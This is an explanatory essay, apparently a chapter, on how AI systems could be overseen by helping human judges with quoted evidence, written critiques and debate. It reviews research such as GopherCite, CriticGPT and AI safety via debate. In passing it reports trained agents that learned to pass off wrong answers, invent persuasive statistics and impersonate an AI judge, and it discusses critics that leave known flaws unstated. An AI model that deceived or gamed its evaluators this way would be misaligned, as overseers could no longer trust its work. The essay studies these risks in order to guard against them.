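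Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). This finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on human judges. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The participants weren't trying to check facts, and a judge who was might do better, but apparently people don't notice false claims just by reading them in a conversation.

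### Whether time, expertise or pay would help

One objection is that the judges were rushed, unqualified or poorly paid. Lack of time probably explains many of the reading judges' errors. A passage in that task was roughly 3,750 words long, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the judges had only three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. At 15 minutes each, the 8,525 verdicts behind one of the reward models would take about 2,100 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person, which a large developer could easily pay for.

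The people who gave those 8,525 verdicts had no time limit. But according to Chandna and colleagues, they didn't have the whole story to read, and the agent trained on their verdicts still became much better at passing off wrong answers as right. Extra time helps only a little when a judge can't check an argument against its source. People judging programs could use the extra time to write more tests, which should catch programs that pass only easy ones.

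Paying judges more for correct verdicts seems less promising. Wen and colleagues paid reading judges $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and paid programming judges $9 for being confidently right and $1 for being confidently wrong. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but made more mistakes. Pay might help more where people aren't already trying to be accurate. ChatGPT's users, for example, press thumbs up because they like an answer, and they aren't paid to check whether it is right.

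There is less evidence about whether expertise helps, because Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge helped only modestly. OpenAI's expert testers did notice something wrong with GPT-4o, but their concerns became useful only after OpenAI decided to let such concerns block a release and to measure sycophancy directly. Replacing people with an AI judge does not easily solve the problem either, since in a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind a model learned to impersonate its AI judge.

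All three remedies also assume that someone with enough time, expertise or pay would get the answer right. Wen and colleagues ensured this by choosing tasks with known answers.

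## Quoted evidence: GopherCite, a model trained to cite its sources

The reading agent that Wen and colleagues trained could persuade a judge with invented statistics. An agent can't do that if it must back every answer with a passage copied word for word from a real document. Quoted evidence is the simplest of three kinds of help that researchers have offered judges. The other two are written critiques and debate.

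*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's version, GopherCite. DeepMind built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and published the paper in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GopherCite showed users the passage that supported its answer, whereas LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the same period, gave only a web address and left users to find the relevant passage themselves.

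### From a search to a rated answer

GopherCite sent the question to Google Search unchanged and collected the top results, including any from unreliable sites. The model read the pages one at a time and wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each consisting of a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. As the model wrote a quotation, the software blocked any text that didn't appear in the page, so it could not misquote the page.

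Software can't guarantee that a quotation backs up the claim, so Menick and colleagues paid people to rate the answers. Raters marked an answer as plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. They marked it as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A rater who knew that the answer was false, or who needed more information, was supposed to mark it as unsupported. Raters also picked which of two answers they preferred.

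GopherCite first learned to imitate answers that raters had found plausible and supported. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons. They used it for reinforcement learning and to choose which candidate answer GopherCite would show the user. If the chosen candidate's reward fell below a threshold, GopherCite could answer "I don't know" instead.

Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the quotation but not the rest of the page, so that its input matched what a human judge would see. The model could therefore learn to recognize quotations that looked convincing, but it could not detect what they left out.

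### Scores with and without declining

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on short factual questions that people had typed into Google and on requests for explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported.

| | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 115 | 121 |
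| Imitation only, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Best version, answering everything | 80% | 67% |
| Best version, answering 70% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

Answers and paragraphs selected by human annotators scored 83.5% on the factual questions. The margins of error were about six points, so the test can't show whether GopherCite did worse. Most of GopherCite's improvement came from choosing the best of many candidates. The version that was trained only to imitate good answers and then picked from 64 candidates scored 80% on the factual questions, slightly better than the 75% for the version that was also trained with reinforcement learning.

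When the model declines to answer some questions, it gives fewer bad answers but also fewer good ones. Out of 100 factual questions, the best version gave about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones when it had to answer them all. When it answered only 70, it gave at least 63 good answers and at most 7 bad ones, so it avoided about 13 bad answers but lost about 17 good ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

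The raters paid attention to the quotations. When the researchers paired correct answers with random sentences from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5% of the answers.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% to be plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.4% as true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were judged plausible and supported but not true. GopherCite gave answers that were both true and informative about as often as Gopher did without quotations (22% against 21%).

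Requiring a model to quote its evidence favours claims that someone has written down. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support with a quote, because few people write that energy drinks don't make you grow wings. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", since it could quote an article that debunked the 10% myth.

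The raters' comments suggest they knew the Red Bull answer wasn't literally true. They seem to have been unsure how to apply the instructions, so this failure is only weak evidence that quotations deceive people. Real quotations can mislead more seriously by leaving things out.

Another question was what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page titled *Fahrenheit 451*, which describes Guy Montag as a fireman "employed to burn outlawed books, along with the houses they are hidden in". The quotation is accurate, and the raters marked the answer as supported. But the quotation doesn't mention that *Fahrenheit 451* is a novel, and GopherCite had no reason to add a sentence saying so. A judge who doesn't know the book might take Montag for a real person, and checking the quotation against the page word by word would not correct her.

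With scientific evidence, the judge is less likely to know what is missing. Suppose 20 trials have tested a herbal remedy that does nothing, and each had a 5% chance of reporting a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one reported a benefit is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). An agent could quote that trial accurately and omit the others. Choosing among 64 candidate answers could make this worse, because a clear positive result probably looks more convincing than a careful summary of mixed ones. Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent, as in debate, to quote the evidence the first agent left out.

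### Sparrow

In September 2022, DeepMind extended the approach to a chatbot, Sparrow, which could search the web and show evidence for its replies. DeepMind (2022) explained that even experts find it difficult to verify such replies, so it asked participants whether a reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, which people can assess without knowing the subject. On factual questions, 78% of Sparrow's replies passed both tests. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the researchers also checked replies themselves and found about 80% true or mostly true. Support may therefore be a reasonable guide to truth on ordinary questions, even though it was a poor one on TruthfulQA.

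Despite the evidence, Sparrow relied more on stereotypes after reinforcement learning. Its bias scores rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test and from 0.05 to 0.10 on another. Judges who read one conversation at a time can miss such a pattern, like the reviewer who sees only single loan refusals. Web search can even help a biased agent justify its answers, since Sparrow's searches also turned up pages that supported stereotypes.

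### Citations in current products

Search engines and AI assistants now routinely cite sources, but they usually link to a whole page and write the claim in their own words. As a result, they can cite a page that doesn't contain the claim, an error that GopherCite's design made easy to spot. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported that half of the responses from AI search engines lacked supportive citations. More recent error rates vary widely.

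Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases the retrieved text did not address the claim, but 4.1% of all claims conflicted with their sources.

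The results were much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

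Several differences could explain the gap between these two results. Many of the health questions were long and described a particular person's situation, so a suitable page may not have existed. Xu and colleagues also checked single claims, whereas a whole statement can fail because of one unsupported detail. Agnoli and colleagues' 56.7% estimate already corrects for the errors of their classifier, which was often too strict.

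AI systems that do longer research do not clearly do better. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

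These figures may be too pessimistic, because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The error rate depends on the task and on how strictly researchers define support.

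Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. For the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the accuracy of the overviews rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Perhaps the newer model relies more on what it learned in training and then finds links to match. Google said the study had "serious holes". AI models judged the answers, although Oumi checked some verdicts by hand and adjusted for the models' error rates.

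### Whether readers check

An unsupported citation does less harm if readers notice it, but readers rarely check citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants checked them in only 9.8% of cases. Those who checked tended to trust the answers less. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, which suggests that checking works.

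A reader who checked a random tenth of the cited statements in Google's health summaries would leave about nine in ten of the unsupported ones unchecked. The extra attention that citations attract may not help much either. Participants in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) spent more time on answers with references and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that participants noticed invalid references.

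The effort involved is probably part of the reason. The health summaries averaged 283 words, which takes about a minute to read, and those with citations cited an average of 8.5 pages. If each page had 1,000 words, reading them all would take over half an hour. A developer can pay judges to read the cited pages during training, or put the relevant passage next to the claim, as GopherCite did.

### Which errors evidence can repair

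Quoted evidence works best when a judge lacks a fact that someone has recorded. If the cellist read the two death rates in a quotation from a medical trial, she would have to trust the trial but not the agent that found it. Developers can also automate much of the checking. The classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human coders on 81% of statements, and it mostly erred by rejecting statements that the coders thought the source supported.

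Better citations alone may not make answers better. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported a health summary and how accurate the summary was by physician-written standards. The summaries also earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. A citation check can't detect omissions because it covers only the statements an answer contains. If an agent quoted the death rates to the cellist but left out the risk to her hand, every statement would still pass the check.

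Quotations also don't show that a conclusion follows from them. If the trial included only patients with tumours in their legs, someone would have to argue that its results apply to a forearm. GopherCite could give only one quotation per answer and could not include such an argument. Menick and colleagues pointed out that some true claims have no suitable quotation. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, an agent would need to check every president's occupations.

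A quotation also cannot settle how much the cellist values playing. An agent could quote musicians who faced the same choice, but their accounts would be evidence only of what those musicians valued.

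## Written critiques: models that point out flaws a reader would miss

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer. Unlike a citation check, it can point out an omission, such as an answer's failure to mention a risk to a cellist's hand. In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI trained models to write critiques for human judges. The critiques helped people find many more flaws, but the models also reported flaws that weren't there.

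### Summaries written to mislead

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king, and an answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so the critique was that the answer should have mentioned a video game.

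The researchers trained the model by imitation in three rounds. Contractors first wrote summaries for it to copy. They then wrote about 15,000 critiques, mostly of the model's own summaries, from which it learned to write critiques. Finally, they marked which of the model's critiques were valid and helpful so that it could learn to rank them. Because the same model wrote both summaries and critiques, the critic had the same knowledge as the agent it was criticising.

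To have known flaws to check against, the researchers asked contractors to write some misleading summaries and record the intended flaw in each. The flaws had to be serious but slow to spot, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or omitting an important point that readers easily overlook. Other contractors, who had never seen the text, judged the summaries by listing every flaw they could find. Half of these judges could use up to eight critiques from the model.

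Critiques raised the share of planted flaws that judges found from 27% to 45%, with a margin of about five points on each figure. The assisted judges were not noticeably less careful about what they accepted. The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted judges' objections valid, compared with 73% for unassisted judges. The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with critiques.

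Assistance also made judges harsher on model-written summaries. The share in which they found flaws rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no known flaws to compare against, so some of the change could be fussiness, and the biggest increase was in minor objections. The planted flaws are better evidence, though the assisted judges still missed more than half of them. The texts were only about 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and the judges were told to read no more than they needed, so reading the whole text carefully might have helped as much as the critiques did.

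### Producing, recognising and stating

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their critiques improved even faster. Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques covered all the flaws it could detect. They compared its ability to produce a good answer, recognise a bad one, and state what is wrong in a way that a person can confirm.

Suppose a model writes two summaries of each of 100 texts, and each summary has a 60% chance of being right. For 36 texts both summaries will be right, for 16 both will be wrong, and for the other 48 only one will be right. How many right summaries we end up with depends on who chooses:

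| Who chooses between the two summaries | Right summaries |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 36 + 24 = 60 |
| The model, which recognises the bad one in 32 of the 48 pairs and guesses in 16 | 36 + 32 + 8 = 76 |
| A judge, who confirms a flaw the model states in 20 of the 48 pairs and guesses in 28 | 36 + 20 + 14 = 70 |

Critiques help this judge, raising her score from 60 to 70. But in 12 pairs, the model recognised the bad summary without stating a flaw she could confirm. She guesses wrong in half of these, which is why she gets six fewer pairs right than the model does.

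Those 12 pairs are the worrying case. A more capable critic may find flaws that a weaker one can't recognise, but if a critic recognises a flaw and doesn't tell the judge, greater ability might only increase the number of flaws it leaves unstated. Training on her assisted verdicts would then reward answers with those unstated flaws. An agent built from the same model can recognise the flaws too, so it may be able to learn which ones it can include without being penalised. None of this requires the model to conceal anything deliberately, though deliberate concealment would be a further problem.

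Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries, and it was about the same size for small and large models. The gap doesn't prove that the models knew of particular flaws, because a model could have guessed from the writing style that a summary came from a contractor who often made mistakes. Among simpler tasks, they also found a gap on a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading comprehension, choosing by critique worked better than choosing by the model's own verdict. Critiques had an advantage in these tests because an outside check rejected invalid ones, so a model could try an objection it wasn't sure of.

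### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to review code written by ChatGPT. This training could in principle teach it to write critiques that merely sounded convincing. To guard against this, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it.

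For comparison, people from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Many also didn't know the software libraries used in the code. The researchers were sure some people could beat the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers rather than the best ones.

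The size of CriticGPT's lead on naturally occurring bugs is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases. But OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.

Both models reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. A longer list of problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, added a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every problem it listed, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques with more false claims. They didn't know which setting would be best for training.

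People working with CriticGPT edited its critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those people wrote alone. So people helped mostly by removing false claims. This was still useful, because no setting of the bonus let the model alone be as thorough with so few invented and trivial problems.

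McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code tasks, that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a substantially lower rating in 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because it chose which answers to flag and the reviewers read its argument.

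The researchers did not train ChatGPT with the assisted verdicts. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own, which an agent might learn to exploit. Later experiments trained critics against an agent.

### Code review in daily use

OpenAI now has a model review every code change its engineers propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 the model was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It can search the whole project and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code.

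Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Say that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 50% likely to be correct saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5), but one that is 20% likely to be correct costs a minute (12 − 5 − 8). During training, a critic can afford to be more sensitive, since no person has to read its false alarms.

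Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. These figures can't reveal that, because they measure only how often comments lead to changes, and nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

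Other evidence is less favourable. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which reviews from a model increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviews didn't save the developers time or make them more confident either. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes and raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made. About 40% of the issues that only ChatGPT raised were meaningful, and somebody would still have to discard the rest.

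### Whether people improve on the model's verdict

Having people review a model's verdicts can be more accurate than using those verdicts directly, even when the model is more accurate than the people are on their own. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers knew whether 143 of these claims were correct, including 120 into which they had put an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while a model that searched the literature got 72.7% right. After the specialists read the model's verdicts and arguments and decided whether to change their answers, their accuracy rose to 80.4%.

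| Specialist's first verdict | Model's verdict | Claims | Specialist right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists mostly accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones, which is what assisted judgement needs. When they and the model were both wrong, the model's argument never led the specialists to the right answer. After two more rounds with stronger models, the specialists reached 90.9%.

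Since 120 of the 143 claims contained an error, a judge who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Some of the early improvement could come from specialists becoming more suspicious. Suspicion alone can't explain a score of 90.9%, but the specialists also saw the same claims several times, which may have helped. When Huang and colleagues had one model audit another, the result was also more accurate than the audited model alone, so a person may not have been necessary.

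*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that using people's judgments only where a model was unsure improved accuracy. People and the model each checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, 1,918 in total. Individual people got 75.1% right and the model got 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, while a majority vote of people got 71.3%. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

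On the hard sentences, showing people more of the model's work, including its reasoning and verdict, made them more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Shah and colleagues had warned that a persuasive explanation could lead judges to defer to the assistant. Quotations alone helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. These results are a reason for caution about critiques, because critiques argue for a conclusion as well as supplying evidence.

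With practice, people's unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. The version with the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were alone. Assistance that helps a new judge may hinder an experienced one, so developers would have to keep testing it.

People also struggle to check transcripts of agents' actions. In three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat log with a diagram of the agent's workflow. Two of six people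 with the diagram correctly identified one particular error, and nobody with the chat log did. These studies changed the display of the agent's work but didn't give participants critiques of it, so they mainly show that better presentation still leaves many errors for a critic to find.

### When a critique is easy to check

Critiques are supposed to help because checking one is easier than finding the flaw. This is often true of code. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only in a folder called "/safedir", and it tests whether the file's location starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. A reviewer has to think like an attacker to find this bug, but she can confirm it by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and seeing whether the program opens a file in it.

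Finding flaws in code may be easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation the coding agent used, and it still caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had confirmed. But its performance fell faster on code written by the agent than on code written by people, and the test couldn't include bugs that nobody had found.

A misleading emphasis is much harder to check. Suppose a summary of a company's 100-page annual report spends nine sentences on new products and one on a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company. Every sentence is true, but a critic objects that the summary plays down the lawsuit. To decide whether that is fair, the judge has to know how likely the company is to lose and how the lawsuit compares with everything else in the report. By then she has done most of the work of writing the summary herself. She can't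 accept all such objections either, because every summary leaves out nearly everything and a critic can always name something that was omitted.

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques, most of which were about omissions. When people compared two critiques, they agreed on which was better about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. So critiques don't seem to have been easier to judge than summaries on this task. Saunders and colleagues also conceded that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one.

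A critique can also mislead by what it emphasizes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper isn't enough to show which ratings were better, but the critique may have drawn all four people's attention to the same issues. If the critique was slanted, their agreement would have hidden the slant.

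One possible remedy is to have another model criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this makes judging easier by moving people's attention from details to general principles. But its experiments suggest that models need training to identify the critical errors, since they tend only to combine the judgements they review. Even a good second critic would have to say how much the lawsuit matters, and the judge would again need to know the report to check that claim.

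One critic can fairly object to a summary that puts the cellist's survival before her hand, and another can object just as fairly to one that puts her hand first. Both objections are accurate, and no fact about the treatments determines which one should count.

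## Debate: two models argue before a judge

A critique can be slanted, so the judge may need a second model to criticise it, and the first model may have a good reply. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed turning this exchange into a game and training models to win it. They hoped that models playing it very well would give honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability to answer.

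In the simplest version, two models are given a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps after being told to choose whichever model said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train a single model by having it play both sides, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, the model could answer questions without an opponent or a judge. As in RLHF, a reward model could replace the judge in most training debates.

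Unlike contestants in a debating competition, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A model can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Developers make the models compete, rather than reward both for being honest, because they have no test of honesty and the models could earn a shared reward by agreeing on the same falsehood.

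### Alaska or Bali

Suppose the judge asks two models where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so she prefers it. The first model points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and she switches to Alaska. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks, and she switches back. She may have felt sure after each statement, but twice a fact she didn't have changed her mind. So the debate continues, even if she feels ready to decide, until one of the models has nothing left to say that it expects to change her verdict.

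The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. All the possible points and replies form a tree. With 10 replies at each of six turns, the tree has a million paths, and she reads only one. Irving and colleagues argued that one path is enough if both models play perfectly, because a model with a stronger reply would have used it. The models also have to stick to their answers. If the first model responded to the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, it should lose, since it would be admitting that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

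By the end of a debate, further statements should no longer change the judge's mind. If each one still reverses her verdict, the method isn't working. Developers can check this by asking for her verdict at several points.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters in 2026 had nobody arguing against them. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent would answer them, but this helps the judge only if being right gives the opponent an advantage.

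One reason to expect such an advantage is that a lie has to fit everything else the judge can find out. Irving and colleagues built a website where two players argue before a judge about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Only the players can see the photograph, but each may show the judge one pixel. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it's a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would leave more green above or below the spot, so the liar needs another story. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

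They also ran an experiment without people or language, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. Two players saw the whole picture and took turns revealing those pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct digit.

| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must state its answer first |
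|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did much better when the liar had to commit to an answer, because the liar could no longer adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed. In the last column, the honest player succeeded only if it beat all nine wrong digits. The liar succeeded most often when it claimed that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had ink.

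This is encouraging evidence that opponents can help a weak judge by choosing what it sees. But a player can't falsify a pixel, only choose it misleadingly, as with a word-for-word quotation. The players also relied on search instead of learning to debate. For each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, which nobody could do with a person.

### One helper and two opponents

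Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to compare what a judge can check with and without an opposing debater. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. The questions such a program can answer by itself form the class P.

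With one helper, the program can also check answers to questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. For example, a large Sudoku grid may take very long to fill in, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. RLHF puts the judge in a similar position. The agent can find answers that she couldn't, as long as she can recognise a good one.

Other questions, such as whether the player to move in a board game can force a win, don't seem to have short proofs. A helper could name a winning move, but to prove that it wins, they would have to say how to meet every reply, and every reply after that. If the opponent has 10 options at each of 10 turns, the plan has to cover 10 billion sequences of replies. A judge with two perfect players can get the answer by having them play the game. She only needs to know the rules and see who wins.

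In symbols, the first debater is right about a question q when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

That is, there is a first statement x₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₂), there is a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H says yes. With one statement, the formula covers NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, it covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

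The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer. It assumes that the judge never makes mistakes and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It doesn't cover how training could produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

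### Finding one false step in 1,024

The same idea lets a judge settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking one step. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, and each step turns one number into another by a rule that the judge can apply. One model, the proposer, claims a final result, and the other, the challenger, says it's wrong. The proposer then has to state the number reached after step 512. If the challenger accepts that number, only the last 512 steps remain in dispute. If it rejects the number, only the first 512 do.

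If the proposer's only false step is number 700, the debate goes like this:

| Round | Proposer states the result of step | Challenger | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697–704 |
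| 8 | 700 | rejects | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 |

Both models now accept the result of step 699 and disagree about step 700, so the judge applies the rule once and sees who is right. If the final result had been correct, the proposer could have stated the true number every time and passed the last check, whatever the challenger did. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30.

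The challenger has much more work to do than the judge, because it must do the calculation or have some other way to tell whether to accept the number at step 512. The method fails if chance plays a part in each step. A dishonest proposer could then choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, it could report 1,024 coin tosses that all came up heads, and no single toss would look suspicious.

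### What a human judge would have to manage

People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If one model opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other model's reply may depend on a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, selecting better ones or taking a majority vote. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time, but a vote doesn't correct a bias that the judges share.

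The judge may also have to rule on claims she doesn't understand. A dispute about a proof thousands of pages long could narrow to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. Sometimes she can still check its logic. If both models accept that functor F is the left adjoint of functor G, and that a functor has only one left adjoint, she can conclude that no other functor is the left adjoint of G, without knowing what "functor" or "left adjoint" means. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people could judge such debates well enough for honesty to be the best strategy.

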